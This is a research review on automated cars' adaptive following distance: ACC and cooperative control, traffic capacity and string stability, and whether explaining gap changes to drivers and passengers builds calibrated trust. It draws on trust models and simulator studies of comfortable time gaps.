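# Does explaining an automated car's following distance build trust? Evidence on driver and passenger acceptance

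## How an automated car's following distance is set, and by whom

Newer designs of automated car change their distance from the vehicle ahead as they drive. They may do so because of rain, a queue two kilometres on, a car about to merge, or a radio instruction from a traffic controller. The people inside feel the car slow down or close up, and human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask whether it helps to tell them the reason. This matters because a driver who dislikes the new distance can usually cancel it by touching a pedal. Experiments have examined several aspects of the question, but none has tested it directly by changing the following distance for a reason the occupants cannot see and comparing those who are told the reason with those who are not.

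"Occupant" covers both a driver who must supervise the car and a passenger who cannot intervene. An occupant's role depends on the level of automation, as defined by the engineering body SAE International. At level 1, the car controls either speed or steering and the driver does the rest. At level 2, the car controls both while the driver supervises. At level 3, the person may stop watching but must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no person within set limits, such as a mapped district or a stretch of motorway.

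In this field, trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Acceptance is the willingness to use the system and let its decisions stand. Researchers measure acceptance with ratings or by counting overrides, in which an occupant ends or cancels a manoeuvre by taking control or pressing a button. Ratings and overrides can give different results. A driver may rate a gap as too long but not override the system, or trust the system fully but press the accelerator because she is late.

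### The time gap and the systems that keep it

Engineers usually state following distance in seconds. The time gap is the clear distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following car's speed, so a car travelling 37 m behind another at 110 km/h (30.6 metres a second) has a time gap of 1.2 s. Many studies call this "time headway", but strictly, headway is measured from front bumper to front bumper and so includes the length of the leading vehicle (Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu, 2014, *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams*). A 5 m leading car adds about 0.16 s at 110 km/h and 0.6 s at 30 km/h. The rest of this report uses "time gap".

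Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows to keep a set time gap behind the vehicle ahead. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe it as a system with two modes. On an open road it tracks the driver's speed setting. Behind another vehicle it matches that vehicle's speed and regulates the gap, without ever exceeding the speed setting. A widely used model of the second mode, which El-Baklish, Kouvelas and Makridis (2024), in *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency*, take as their starting point, computes the car's acceleration *a* like this:

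*a* = *k*₁(*d* − *d*₀ − *Tv*) + *k*₂(*v*ₗ − *v*)

Here *d* is the clear distance, *d*₀ the distance at a standstill, *T* the time gap, *v* the car's own speed and *v*ₗ the speed of the vehicle ahead. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the car reacts to an error in distance and to a difference in speed. Changing the gap setting changes only *T*. If *T* rises, the first bracket turns negative even though the distance and speeds have not yet changed, and the car slows until it reaches the new distance.

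Most ACC systems hold the time gap constant, so the distance in metres doubles when the speed doubles. An occupant can therefore see the space ahead grow on a motorway even though the setting has not changed. The formula includes the standstill distance *d*₀ because a pure time gap shrinks to almost nothing at walking pace. Tightly coupled platoons instead keep the distance in metres constant. Shladover and colleagues compare the sensation to a mechanical link between the vehicles, and explain that such a platoon needs radio data from its leader to remain stable. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) presents a controller of this kind for older cars, on the grounds that fewer vehicles fit on a road when following distances grow with speed.

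Cooperative ACC (CACC) is ACC that also receives data by radio from other vehicles, so it can respond sooner and follow more closely. An ordinary ACC car has to sense that the car ahead has slowed, process the measurement and act on it, and the next car back can respond only when it detects the result. Shladover and colleagues calculate that, with a delay of 1.5 s per car, the fourth car in a line detects the first car's braking after 4.5 s. The braking also gets harder down the line. In tests by their research programme, California PATH at Berkeley, gentle braking at 0.1 g by the first car could become 0.3 g by the fourth. A CACC car can receive a braking command within about a tenth of a second of the car ahead, before that car's speed has measurably changed. This allows it to keep a gap of around 0.6 s, compared with an average of about 1.4 s for people driving manually.

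### Who chooses the gap

In an ordinary ACC car, the driver chooses the following gap from a few settings, and the system holds it with little regard to circumstances. Li and Yang (2025), in *Data-driven analysis of ACC car-following time gaps for different driving contexts*, a master's thesis with Volvo Cars, observe that current ACC relies mainly on speed, whereas people also vary their gap with the light, the type of vehicle ahead and the traffic joining from a slip road. They recommend that ACC do the same. With a *commanded gap*, the car's own software, a roadside controller or a platoon, rather than the driver, sets the time gap that the car keeps.

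Kesting and colleagues (2008), as summarised by El-Baklish and colleagues, describe an early and much-cited design for software that sets the gap. Their system adds a layer above the ACC. The layer uses smoothed measurements of traffic speed and information from the road about where the active bottlenecks are to sort the traffic into one of five states: free traffic, the upstream front of a jam (where arriving cars brake), congested traffic, the downstream front (where cars accelerate away), or a bottleneck section. It then looks up the state in a table, the "driving strategy matrix", to adjust the parameters of the car-following model. At the downstream front, for instance, it shortens the time gap so that cars leave the jam closer together. In simulation, travel times fell even when only 5% of cars had the system.

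A car passing through a single jam would go through most of the rows in that table in a few minutes. As it left the jam, it would speed up and follow more closely at the same time, which may well look wrong to someone who expects more room at higher speed.

Later designs differ in what triggers a change in the gap and how often it changes. El-Baklish and colleagues split the gap into a constant part, which applies when traffic flows evenly, and a variable part, which a feedback rule adds when the vehicle ahead disturbs the flow. *SAINT-ACC* (2021) uses a learned agent, trained to balance traffic flow, safety and comfort, to pick a gap from a preset list every second. A large change of gap takes much longer than a second to carry out, so the target could change again before the car reaches it. Some learned driving models have no gap setting. The distance results from the model's general behaviour,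 and the owner can influence it only by choosing a style profile, such as a calmer or a brisker one.

A car's following distance can also be set from outside the car. *Infrastructure assisted adaptive driving to stabilise heterogeneous vehicle strings* (Wang, 2018) proposes a roadside system that detects a disturbance downstream, calculates a time gap and reaction strengths for one connected car, and sends them by radio. The car returns to its default settings once the disturbance has died away. In simulation, adjusting that car's gap calmed the cars behind it, but the test didn't show how a person in the car would react. *Real time adaptive cruise control strategy for motorways* (Manolis, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2020) describes a strategy that changes the time gap and acceleration strength of all ACC cars in a motorway section at once.

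Public agencies have planned for such commands. Caltrans, California's transport department, has worked on roadside communication that adjusts cars' speed and gap settings to local traffic. *RSE CACC Operations Functional Area*, from the Chicago region's planning agency, CMAP, specifies roadside equipment that recommends gaps and speeds to platoons. *Integrated Highway Prototype Using Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA)*, a fact sheet from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a track test in which a car requested platooning rules from a cloud service, which sent its response to all the vehicles.

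The most detailed plan is *Improve Freeway Mobility (IFM) Using Cooperative Automation* (2019), a set of draft requirements from the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners (CAMP), an industry research partnership, and the US Department of Transportation. The road operator divides the motorway into segments and broadcasts a target speed and a target time gap for each. The operator may change these targets for curves, congestion, incidents, queues or bad weather. The driver switches the cooperative mode on and can leave it at any time by braking. While it is on, the driver may lengthen the gap beyond the target but may not shorten it.

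CAMP's rule differs from the one in a design by Spiliopoulou and colleagues that El-Baklish and colleagues describe. In that design, the car applies whichever is smaller, the driver's own setting or the gap that the traffic controller suggests, so a driver who prefers 2.0 s can end up at 1.2 s. Under CAMP's rule, the car in effect applies the larger value, so a driver who prefers 1.2 s can end up at 2.0 s and can return to 1.2 s only by leaving the mode. An explanation would have to justify lost room in the first case and an apparently needless delay in the second. Which rule needs more explaining depends partly on how close or how far people will tolerate.

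In a CACC string, the gap also depends on the neighbouring cars. CAMP uses "string" for equipped cars that happen to meet and each control their own speed, unlike a platoon, where a leader determines how the followers behave. The short gap in a string is available only behind a car that transmits, so if an ordinary car cuts in, the follower must drop back to the longer ACC gap. The occupant may not be able to tell from the new car's appearance why it gets more room than the last one.

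The largest road trial of centrally guided cars gave them target speeds rather than following distances. In November 2022, Lee and colleagues put 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. A central planner combined the cars' speed reports with a commercial traffic feed and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. Onboard controllers overrode the factory ACC to act on that target, taking the vehicle ahead into account. Changing the speed also changed the gap, because a car drops back when it slows before the vehicle in front does.

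### What a different gap does to the traffic

Each car on a lane takes up its own length plus the clear distance in front of it. In time, that is the time gap *T* plus the seconds the car needs to cover its own length, *L*/*v*. The number of vehicles that can pass a point in an hour is therefore

*q* = 3600 / (*T* + *L*/*v*)

When cars 5 m long travel in a lane at 110 km/h, a time gap of 1.2 s leaves about 37 m between them and allows the lane to carry about 2,640 vehicles an hour. A gap of 2.0 s leaves about 61 m and reduces the lane's capacity by more than a third, to about 1,660 vehicles an hour.

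The same change makes little difference to a person in one of those cars. The car has to fall back by 24 m. If it does so at 1 metre a second, its speed drops from 110 to about 106 km/h for about 24 seconds and then recovers, and the occupant arrives 0.8 s later. Each car that cuts into the longer gap can add perhaps another second or two, because the car behind has to fall back again to make room for that car's length and a new gap. El-Baklish and colleagues give such lane changes as a reason why drivers may reject large gaps. Even with cut-ins, the delay is small, so it is unlikely to be what annoys people about a longer gap.

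The lane loses its thousand vehicles an hour only if every car changes its gap. If one car in twenty does, the average gap grows by 0.04 s and capacity falls by about 75 vehicles an hour, or 3%. The formula also assumes an unbroken column at constant speed, so it overstates what real roads can carry. For gaps of 1.4 s and 0.6 s it gives about 2,300 and 4,700 vehicles an hour, while in the simulations that Shladover and colleagues review, universal CACC raises capacity from roughly 2,000 to almost 4,000. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, reports the same ceiling of about 4,000 and finds that ACC without the radio link does little for capacity. ACC may even reduce it, because cars on sale tend to keep longer gaps than human drivers, according to *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026).

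If capacity were all that mattered, a controller would shorten every gap and leave it short. The obstacle is string stability, the property that a small disturbance fades as it passes back along a line of cars instead of growing into a wave. Wang derives conditions for it. Applied to the ACC formula above, and ignoring delays, the main condition comes down to

*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* > 2

so a longer time gap makes a line of cars more stable. With *k*₁ = 0.2 and *k*₂ = 0.6, values chosen only for illustration, the threshold lies near 1.4 s: a line at 1.2 s would amplify a touch of the brakes, and a line at 2.0 s would absorb it. Delays in sensing and in the engine make the real condition stricter.

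Measurements on cars support this. El-Baklish and colleagues analysed test-track data from lines of five and ten commercial cars using adaptive cruise control, and estimated how much each car magnified the speed changes of the one in front. Cars consistently magnified these changes less at the longest gap setting than at the shortest. They also cite trials in which lines of cars at short gaps carried the most traffic in steady flow but lost most of that advantage after a disturbance. A variable gap is therefore appealing because it can be short in steady flow, lengthen when a disturbance arrives, and shorten again afterwards.

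A few automated cars can do much to smooth traffic for everyone. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe an experiment in which people drove in a circle until stop-and-go waves formed, as they always did. When one car switched to a smoothing controller, the variation in speed fell by 50 to 80% and fuel use by 20 to 40%. For the Nashville trial, the team trained controllers with reinforcement learning and first compared them in simulation, with 4% of cars automated. In a simulated traffic wave, their low-speed controller improved fuel economy by 18 to 23% and reduced average speed by about 2%. In simulated free-flowing traffic, it cut speed by 28 to 34%. The team deployed it with a high-speed controller, which left free-flow speeds almost unchanged in the simulation.

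The benefits of automatic speed control go largely to other people. Shladover and colleagues list five goals for it and class only one, comfort and convenience, as a purely private benefit to the driver. The other four, which are safety, smoother flow, capacity and lower emissions, also benefit society. A truthful reason for a longer gap may therefore be that the cars behind will have to brake less, and occupants may not respond to that as they would to a warning about ice.

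### What the occupant sees

When the car increases its following distance from 1.2 s to 2.0 s, its occupants experience half a minute of slightly lower speed and see the gap ahead grow. The car's *interface* (abbreviated as HMI in papers) is the displays, sounds and speech that inform them. It can give *what-information*, which states the action ("increasing distance"), and *why-information*, which states the reason ("queue ahead"). Both contribute to *transparency*, which is how well the occupant can tell what the system perceives, what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

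An attentive occupant can often get the first kind of information by looking through the windscreen, although a drift of 1 metre a second is easy to miss. The second kind is harder to get. Occupants can see rain, or a merging car that is already alongside, but a queue 2 km ahead is more than a minute away at 110 km/h and may be hidden by a bend or a lorry. They cannot see a wave of braking that has not yet reached them, or tell that the car in front lacks a radio. The controller's own information can also be out of date. The commercial traffic feed in the Nashville trial was about three minutes behind actual conditions, and Lee and colleagues designed their planner to correct for this lag. Without such a correction, a car could slow for a jam that had already cleared.

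The CAMP draft contains the clearest example of a car acting for a reason its occupant can't see. When the road operator lowers the target speed, the car must slow down regardless of what the vehicle ahead does, even if that means leaving its string of vehicles. The occupant would then see the car in front pull away on what looks like a clear road. The draft's seven requirements for the driver interface cover how the driver switches the mode on, lengthens the gap and overrides the system, but none requires the car to give a reason for its actions.

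## Why a stated reason might raise trust, and why it might not

A car following the CAMP rules might lengthen its gap and display the message "Keeping more distance, queue ahead." Several theories lead to different predictions about how an occupant would respond. Only one of them was first developed for cars, so applying them to a commanded gap requires an extra inference.

### What the message tells the occupant about the car

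Researchers on automated cars often take their definition of trust from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review covering trust between people as well as trust in machines. Lee and See borrow a model from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and letting the car drive without intervening is the behaviour.

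A message can therefore raise a driver's trust in the car, yet the driver may still override it. Self-confidence also matters. In the studies that Lee and See review, operators tended to take manual control when they were confident in themselves and had little trust in the system. A navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Most drivers have chosen their own following distance for years, so they probably find this task familiar too.

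Trust in a system depends on beliefs about three things. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably it has done it. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether their intentions fit the user's goals.

"Keeping more distance" is performance information. The occupant learns from it that the car is dropping back deliberately and has not lost track of the vehicle ahead. "Queue ahead" is mainly process information, because it reveals one of the inputs the software responds to. Neither half of the message gives the purpose of dropping back, which could be to protect the car's occupants or to spare the drivers behind them. In Lee and See's terms, then, the why-information described by interface researchers is mostly process information.

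Occupants will probably infer a purpose if none is stated. Someone who reads "queue ahead" is likely to assume that the extra room is for her own safety. If she later learns that a road operator ordered it to smooth traffic, Lee and See expect the mismatch between her inference and the facts to reduce her trust. They also report that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliable performance alone. This supports stating the purpose, even when it is less flattering than the one the occupant would have guessed.

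The same review gives good grounds for expecting a stated reason to raise trust. A gap between what people expect and what a machine does can undermine trust even when the machine performs well. In simulated industrial plants, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A car that drops back on a clear road may look faulty to its occupant, but a stated reason makes its behaviour predictable.

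A reason could also persuade a driver to wait before overriding the car. People can judge automation that carries out actions only if they let it act. A driver who cancels the longer gap will still find out whether there was a queue, but not how the car would have handled it. If the message delays her by half a minute, she gets to see the car slow down early and gently, and that experience may raise her trust more than the message did.

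### Reasons given before and after the change

Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed uncertainty reduction theory in 1975, drawing on research on conversations between strangers. Gudykunst, Chua and Gray, who studied the theory across cultures, explain that uncertainty concerns both the ability to predict how others will behave and the ability to explain why they behave that way. People reduce uncertainty by making predictions beforehand and finding explanations afterwards.

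Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look who's talking now*, applied the theory to automated cars and derived three hypotheses. A reason should raise trust whenever it comes, because it removes some uncertainty. It should raise trust more if it comes before the car acts, because that prevents worry and gives the driver time to prepare. Trust should be highest when the driver can also veto the action, although deciding takes effort. In their simulator experiment, participants trusted the car more when the reason came before it acted, but their anxiety did not differ.

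Giving the reason early should help less when the car changes its following distance than when it brakes hard. An early message helps partly by keeping the car's action from startling anyone, and a car that drifts back slowly is unlikely to do so even without a message. Its occupant may notice the change only when it is half complete, and a message at that point would still be in time to explain why the car is dropping back.

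A road operator who wants every car in a segment to keep a 2.0 s gap would lose much of the effect if each driver could veto it.

Uncertainty reduction theory also rests on the assumption that people trust a system more when they know more about it. That holds if what they learn is favorable. A driver who learns that her car fell back to benefit strangers may like the system less, even though she is less uncertain than before.

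### Who gains from the longer gap

Fred Davis developed the technology acceptance model in the 1980s to explain why office workers took up some computer systems and ignored others. He adapted it from Ajzen and Fishbein's theory, which Lee and See's chain also draws on. In the model, people intend to use a system if they believe it is useful and easy to use. Other influences, such as training or screen design, work mainly by changing those two beliefs.

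A reason should then increase acceptance only if it makes the system seem more useful to the person reading it. "Queue ahead" can do this, because slowing early and gently spares the occupant a hard stop. "Smoothing traffic behind you" cannot, because it describes a benefit to other people, and it may draw attention to a drawback the occupant had not noticed.

That delay is only a few seconds, but in the model acceptance depends on how useful people believe the system is, and three cars cutting in are far more noticeable than the delay they cause. A message about the delay ("arrival time unchanged") might therefore increase acceptance more than one explaining the reason for the gap. Nobody seems to have proposed this for following distance, although it follows directly from the model.

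Social norms could change the prediction. Ajzen and Fishbein's theory included what people think others expect of them. Davis left this out of the original model, and later versions restored it. If drivers feel that considerate people leave room, or that everyone else on the road is keeping to the same target, a reason that cites benefits to others could work by appealing to that norm. But a driver alone in a car is under little social pressure, because nobody else can see her press the accelerator. The model also deals with adopting a technology over weeks or months, so it may better predict whether she will use the cooperative mode in future than whether she will cancel a particular manoeuvre.

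### Missing information and missing control

The passenger discomfort model came from research on passengers in human-driven cars. In *The Discomfort of Riding Shotgun*, Ittner, Mühlbacher and Weisswange (2020) surveyed 119 people in Germany, 88% of whom had felt uncomfortable at least once as a front-seat passenger. Close following was the most common cause. The researchers then interviewed 24 of the respondents in detail and built the model from the results and two older theories, one of stress and one of self-regulation.

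In the model, a driver repeatedly compares the distance ahead with the distance she prefers and uses the pedals to correct any difference. Her passenger makes the same comparison, but he cannot tell whether she has noticed the car in front, what distance she considers normal or what she is about to do, so he may overestimate the danger. He also has no pedals, so he can only ask her to drop back or try to calm himself. If neither works, he feels exposed, which adds to his discomfort.

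A stated reason gives a passenger information but no control. A passenger in a level 4 car who reads "closing up, leaving queue" knows why the gap is shrinking but still cannot stop it. A level 2 driver can already brake and lacks only the information, so the same message should reduce the driver's discomfort more than the passenger's. Ittner, Mühlbacher and colleagues later treated information and influence as separate remedies and tested devices for each in a simulator (*Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort*, 2023).

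The two handicaps are partly related. In the 24 interviews, passengers who trusted the driver less felt more exposed (a correlation of −0.43), and those who felt more exposed were more uncomfortable (0.56). An explanation that raised trust might therefore make the lack of control easier to bear. Yet trust in the driver was almost uncorrelated with discomfort (0.02). With so few people, each recalling a different incident, these figures only suggest possibilities, including that an explanation could raise trust scores and leave passengers just as tense.

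The model also fits commands that shorten the gap, such as closing up at the end of a jam or joining a CACC string at 0.6 s, much better than commands that lengthen it. Ittner and colleagues wanted to explain fear of situations that look dangerous, and a gap that grows from 1.2 to 2.0 s rarely looks dangerous. A longer gap is more likely to cause irritation, which the model doesn't cover.

### A model in which the gap itself changes trust

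None of these theories quantifies trust. Li, Yu and Lu (2026) quantify it with a small mathematical model in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*. In this kind of platooning, a person drives the first truck and driverless trucks follow, so the gap in question is the one behind the driver, who sees it in the mirrors.

The model tracks two quantities between 0 and 1. *H* is the driver's trust in the following truck. *A* is the follower's score for how reliably the person drives, which Li and colleagues also call trust, while stressing that it is only a computed estimate. At each step the follower sets its distance:

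*d* = *d*ₘᵢₙ[1 + κ(1 − *A*)]

Here *d*ₘᵢₙ is the distance the truck covers in one second, and κ sets how much room the follower adds when it rates the driver poorly. The driver compares the result with the distance he expects, *d*ₑₓₚ, which gives a score *S*:

*S* = 1 − γ[(*d* − *d*ₑₓₚ)/*d*ₑₓₚ]², with a minimum of 0

The constant γ sets how much a mismatch matters. The quality of the person's driving, *q*, is assumed to improve with trust, because a relaxed driver is taken to drive more smoothly:

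*q* = *q*ₘᵢₙ + (*q*ₘₐₓ − *q*ₘᵢₙ)*H*

Finally, both forms of trust move part of the way towards the latest evidence:

new *H* = α*H* + (1 − α)*S*

new *A* = β*A* + (1 − β)*q*

Li and colleagues set κ = 0.5, γ = 2 and α = β = 0.8, and vary *q* from 0.5 to 1. The expected time gap varies randomly around a mean of 1.1 s, with a standard deviation of 0.1 s. Because every distance in the model is proportional to speed, the calculations can use time gaps in seconds instead of distances.

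Take *H* = *A* = 0.8, the starting values in one of their simulations, and an expected gap of exactly 1.1 s.

- **First update.** The gap is 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.10 s. This is what the driver expects, so *S* = 1 and *H* becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84. Driving quality is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, so *A* becomes 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82.
- **Second update.** The gap shrinks to 1 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 1.09 s. The score is still above 0.999, and *H* rises to 0.87. Quality is now 0.92, and *A* rises to 0.84.

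In a second simulation, Li and colleagues add a half-second driving error. The follower drops back from about 28 m to 37 or 38 m and the driver's trust dips, then both recover. The paper describes a downward spiral in which each side's caution increases the other's, but the published values do not allow a lasting one. After the error ends, *q* cannot fall below 0.5, so the gap settles at 1.25 s or less. A 1.25 s gap still scores 0.96 with a driver who expects 1.1 s.

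The model is not based on human data. Its simulations last three seconds, and a person's trust in a truck is unlikely to fall and recover that fast. The form of the equation that updates trust has better support than the values in it. Lee and See describe earlier experiments in which an equation of this type, with trust lagging behind events, accounted for 60 to 86% of the variance in how much operators relied on automation.

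### Where an explanation could enter the model

Li and colleagues recommend explanations but do not include them in their equations. If the follower drops back because the person is driving erratically, they suggest a dashboard message saying so, which may help the driver keep trusting the follower.

One natural place for it is the expected gap. "Queue ahead" may lead an occupant to think that 1.8 s is now the right distance, where a moment ago she would have said 1.1 s. This step is an inference from the model and not part of the paper, and so is the move from a truck driver watching his mirrors to a car occupant looking ahead. A commanded gap also replaces the model's first equation, because the distance no longer depends on *A*. If a controller orders 2.0 s and the occupant's trust starts at 0.80, the remaining equations give these results:

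| Expected gap | Score *S* | Trust after one update | Trust after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s (the message changes nothing) | 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 s | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 1.8 s | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

To keep trust at 0.80, the message has to move the expected gap to about 1.5 s, a little under halfway from its starting value to the commanded gap. A vague reason might not move it that far.

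An explanation that works by changing the occupant's expectations also needs a second message to change them back. Suppose the queue clears and the car returns to a 1.1 s gap while the occupant still expects 1.8 s. The score falls to 0.70 because the original gap is now shorter than the occupant expects.

The reason could instead affect γ, so that the occupant still expects 1.1 s but minds the difference less. The car's return to 1.1 s would then cause no surprise, and an experiment could distinguish these two effects by leaving out the second message.

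The model penalises gaps equally for being too short or too long, which looks wrong for this purpose. For someone who expects a gap of 1.1 s, 0.6 s and 1.6 s both score 0.59. Passengers in Ittner and colleagues' survey complained of close following, so a version for car occupants would probably need a steeper penalty for short gaps.

### Raising trust and calibrating it

In this extended model, a false message protects trust as well as a true one, because the score depends only on whether the gap matches the expectation. The message "queue ahead" protects trust even if the road is empty for the next 20 km. That would be a success if the aim were more trust, but Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

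When trust is poorly calibrated, people who trust a system too much rely on it when they should not, and those who trust it too little reject help they could use. When a system's abilities vary, the *resolution* and *temporal specificity* of trust also matter. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and temporal specificity is how closely it follows changes in ability from moment to moment.

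A car may be right almost every time when it drops back because its own radar has detected something, but much less often when it relies on a traffic feed that is three minutes old. If it shows "queue ahead" in both cases, occupants can't tell which message to trust more. Showing "queue reported three minutes ago" in the second case would let them tell the difference. This would probably lower trust on some occasions, which is appropriate when the information is less reliable.

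Presentation can mislead people about how much to trust a system. Lee and See cite studies in which people's trust in websites depended on layout and photographs, and one in which pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A polished animation of a traffic queue might similarly raise trust whether or not the queue exists.

Misplaced trust in a stated reason is more dangerous when the car shortens the gap than when it lengthens it. An occupant who wrongly accepts a longer gap loses a few seconds, but a supervising driver who accepts a gap of 0.6 s because the display indicates that the car ahead is transmitting may have too little time to brake if that car is not.

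### Predictions that an experiment could test

1. A reason raises trust more when the cause is out of sight, such as a queue 2 km ahead, than when the occupant can see it, such as rain.
2. A reason given before the car drops back works better than one given afterwards, but the difference is smaller than it is for sudden braking.
3. For the same change of gap, "queue ahead" prevents more overrides than "smoothing traffic behind you". If the two work equally well, social norms matter more than the original technology acceptance model allows.
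4. When the gap shortens, passengers who have both a reason and a "more distance" button are more comfortable than those who have only the reason.
5. Occupants who hear why the gap grew, but not that the cause has passed, object more to the car closing up again than occupants who heard nothing at all.
6. If reasons calibrate trust, it falls after a queue fails to appear and recovers after correct messages. If they only raise it, ratings stay high in both cases.

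## Which following distances people accept from an automated car

Whether people in an automated car need an explanation for a new following distance depends partly on how they would feel about it without one. Several experiments have measured this by setting the gap, or letting people choose it, without explaining it. The results indicate how much discomfort an explanation would have to relieve, but not whether it could. In most of these experiments, the gap also stayed constant within each trial, so people judged a fixed distance rather than a change.

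### Where a gap starts to feel too close

In 2010, Lewis-Evans, De Waard and Brookhuis found signs that comfort stays level until the gap to the car ahead shrinks to a critical size and then drops, rather than falling steadily as the car closes up. In their simulator, 40 people steered along a city street at 50 km/h while the computer held one of eight time gaps between 0.5 and 4.0 s. Ratings of risk, difficulty, effort and discomfort stayed low from 4.0 down to 2.0 s and rose at shorter gaps.

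Siebert, Oehl and Pfister (2014), in *The Influence of Time Headway on Subjective Driver States*, repeated the test with 33 students at 50, 100 and 150 km/h, in a fixed-base simulator with a Volkswagen Golf cabin. Each combination of gap and speed lasted a minute. Besides giving the earlier ratings, the students scored how critical the distance was on a scale from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 meant "harmless", 4 to 6 "unpleasant" and 7 to 9 "dangerous". On average they rated gaps of 2.0 s or more harmless at every speed, 1.0 s unpleasant and 0.5 s dangerous. They rated 1.5 s unpleasant at 50 km/h but harmless at the two higher speeds.

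To test for a threshold, Siebert and colleagues fitted one regression line to the gaps from 0.5 to 2.0 s and another to those from 2.5 to 4.0 s. At 100 km/h, the gap explained 52% of the variance in comfort among the short gaps and 2% among the long ones. They concluded that a threshold lies between 1.5 and 2.0 s.

The data fit a gradual worsening that speeds up as the gap shrinks about as well as they fit a threshold. If discomfort were proportional to one divided by the time gap, it would change ten times as much between 0.5 and 2.0 s as between 2.5 and 4.0 s. With a sample of 33, the smaller change could easily go undetected. The published coefficients give some support to a gradual change. For the long gaps, 21 regressions cover seven ratings of risk, effort, comfort and the like at three speeds. In 20 of them the ratings get slightly worse as the gap shrinks, and in the other the slope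 is zero. Only one of the slopes is statistically significant, and the ratings are highly correlated, so this is much weaker evidence than 20 separate results would be.

The students did not mind a gap of 4.0 s either, but they had little reason to, since they could not overtake, nobody cut in, and they were not in a hurry. When they drove manually at what they considered their usual distance, they left between 3 and 4 s on average, well above the 1 to 2 s that most studies find. They may be less tolerant of long gaps on a busy motorway.

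An older Dutch simulator experiment suggests that the gap people prefer depends heavily on the gap they start from. In TNO's *Behavioural aspects of automatic vehicle guidance*, a study for the Dutch transport ministry, people adjusted the gap of an automatically guided car until it felt comfortable. On average, they settled on 0.70 s when the car started very close and 1.46 s when it started far back. Presumably they stopped adjusting as soon as the gap became acceptable, in which case people accept a range of gaps about three quarters of a second wide.

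The researchers at TNO also had people rate their comfort while driving manually in various traffic conditions, and compared the automatic gaps with those ratings. An automatic gap of 0.86 s was about as comfortable as ordinary rush-hour traffic, and a gap of 0.29 s was about as comfortable as the traffic around an incident. So people already put up with a good deal of discomfort on the road, and a designer who takes rush hour as the standard can justify a much shorter gap than one who aims for the comfortable end of Siebert's scale.

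The effect of the starting gap also makes explanations harder to test. In the trust model of the previous section, a message could work by changing the gap that the occupant expects, but TNO's participants shifted their choice by 0.76 s without any message. An experiment therefore needs a control group that experiences the same change in gap without a message. Otherwise, researchers may attribute acceptance to the message when it came from getting used to the distance.

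### Speed, fog and lorries

Drivers in the 2014 experiment still steered. In *How speed and visibility influence preferred headway distances in highly automated driving*, Siebert and Wallis (2019) removed that task too. Thirty-five students sat in a simulated car that drove itself and saw 90 ten-second scenes, covering every combination of ten gaps from 0.5 to 4.0 s, three speeds and three views: a car ahead in clear weather, the same car in light fog, and a lorry ahead in clear weather. They rated their comfort with a lever that ran from uncomfortable (0%) through neutral (50%) to comfortable (100%).

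The table gives the shortest gap at which the median rating was on the comfortable side of neutral.

| Speed | Car ahead, clear | Car ahead, fog | Lorry ahead, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.25 s | 1.75 s | 1.75 s |
| 150 km/h | 1.0 s | 1.25 s | 1.5 s |

In clear weather, these gaps correspond to 21 m at 50 km/h, 35 m at 100 km/h and 42 m at 150 km/h. The students wanted more distance at higher speeds, but the increase was smaller than a constant time gap would produce. A car that keeps a 1.25 s gap at every speed would feel a little close in town and roomy on a fast motorway.

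Some of the steps in the table are uncertain. Half a second is a fairer estimate of fog's effect at 50 km/h than the full second in the table, because the median at 2.0 s was 49.9%, just below the neutral midpoint. Several other medians lie within two points of the midpoint, so a distance can count as "comfortable" when slightly more than half of the 35 students pulled the lever slightly towards themselves.

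Comfort also kept rising above the neutral point. At 100 km/h in clear weather, median comfort rose from 9% at 0.5 s to 52% at 1.25 s, then to 58% at 2.0 s and 73% at 4.0 s. Each extra second of gap added about 56 points below neutral and about 8 points above it. The rise slowed but did not level off, which favours the gradual reading of the 2014 results.

Fog was an exception. At 150 km/h, lengthening the gap from 1.5 to 4.0 s raised the median from 59% to 97% in clear weather, but only from 60% to 62% in fog. Visibility in the fog was 200 m, and at 4.0 s the car ahead was 167 m away. Siebert and Wallis suggest that people may have worried about losing sight of it. Fog is one of the most obvious reasons for a road operator to order a longer gap. Occupants can see the fog for themselves, but the extra distance may do little for their comfort if it makes the only other car fade from view.

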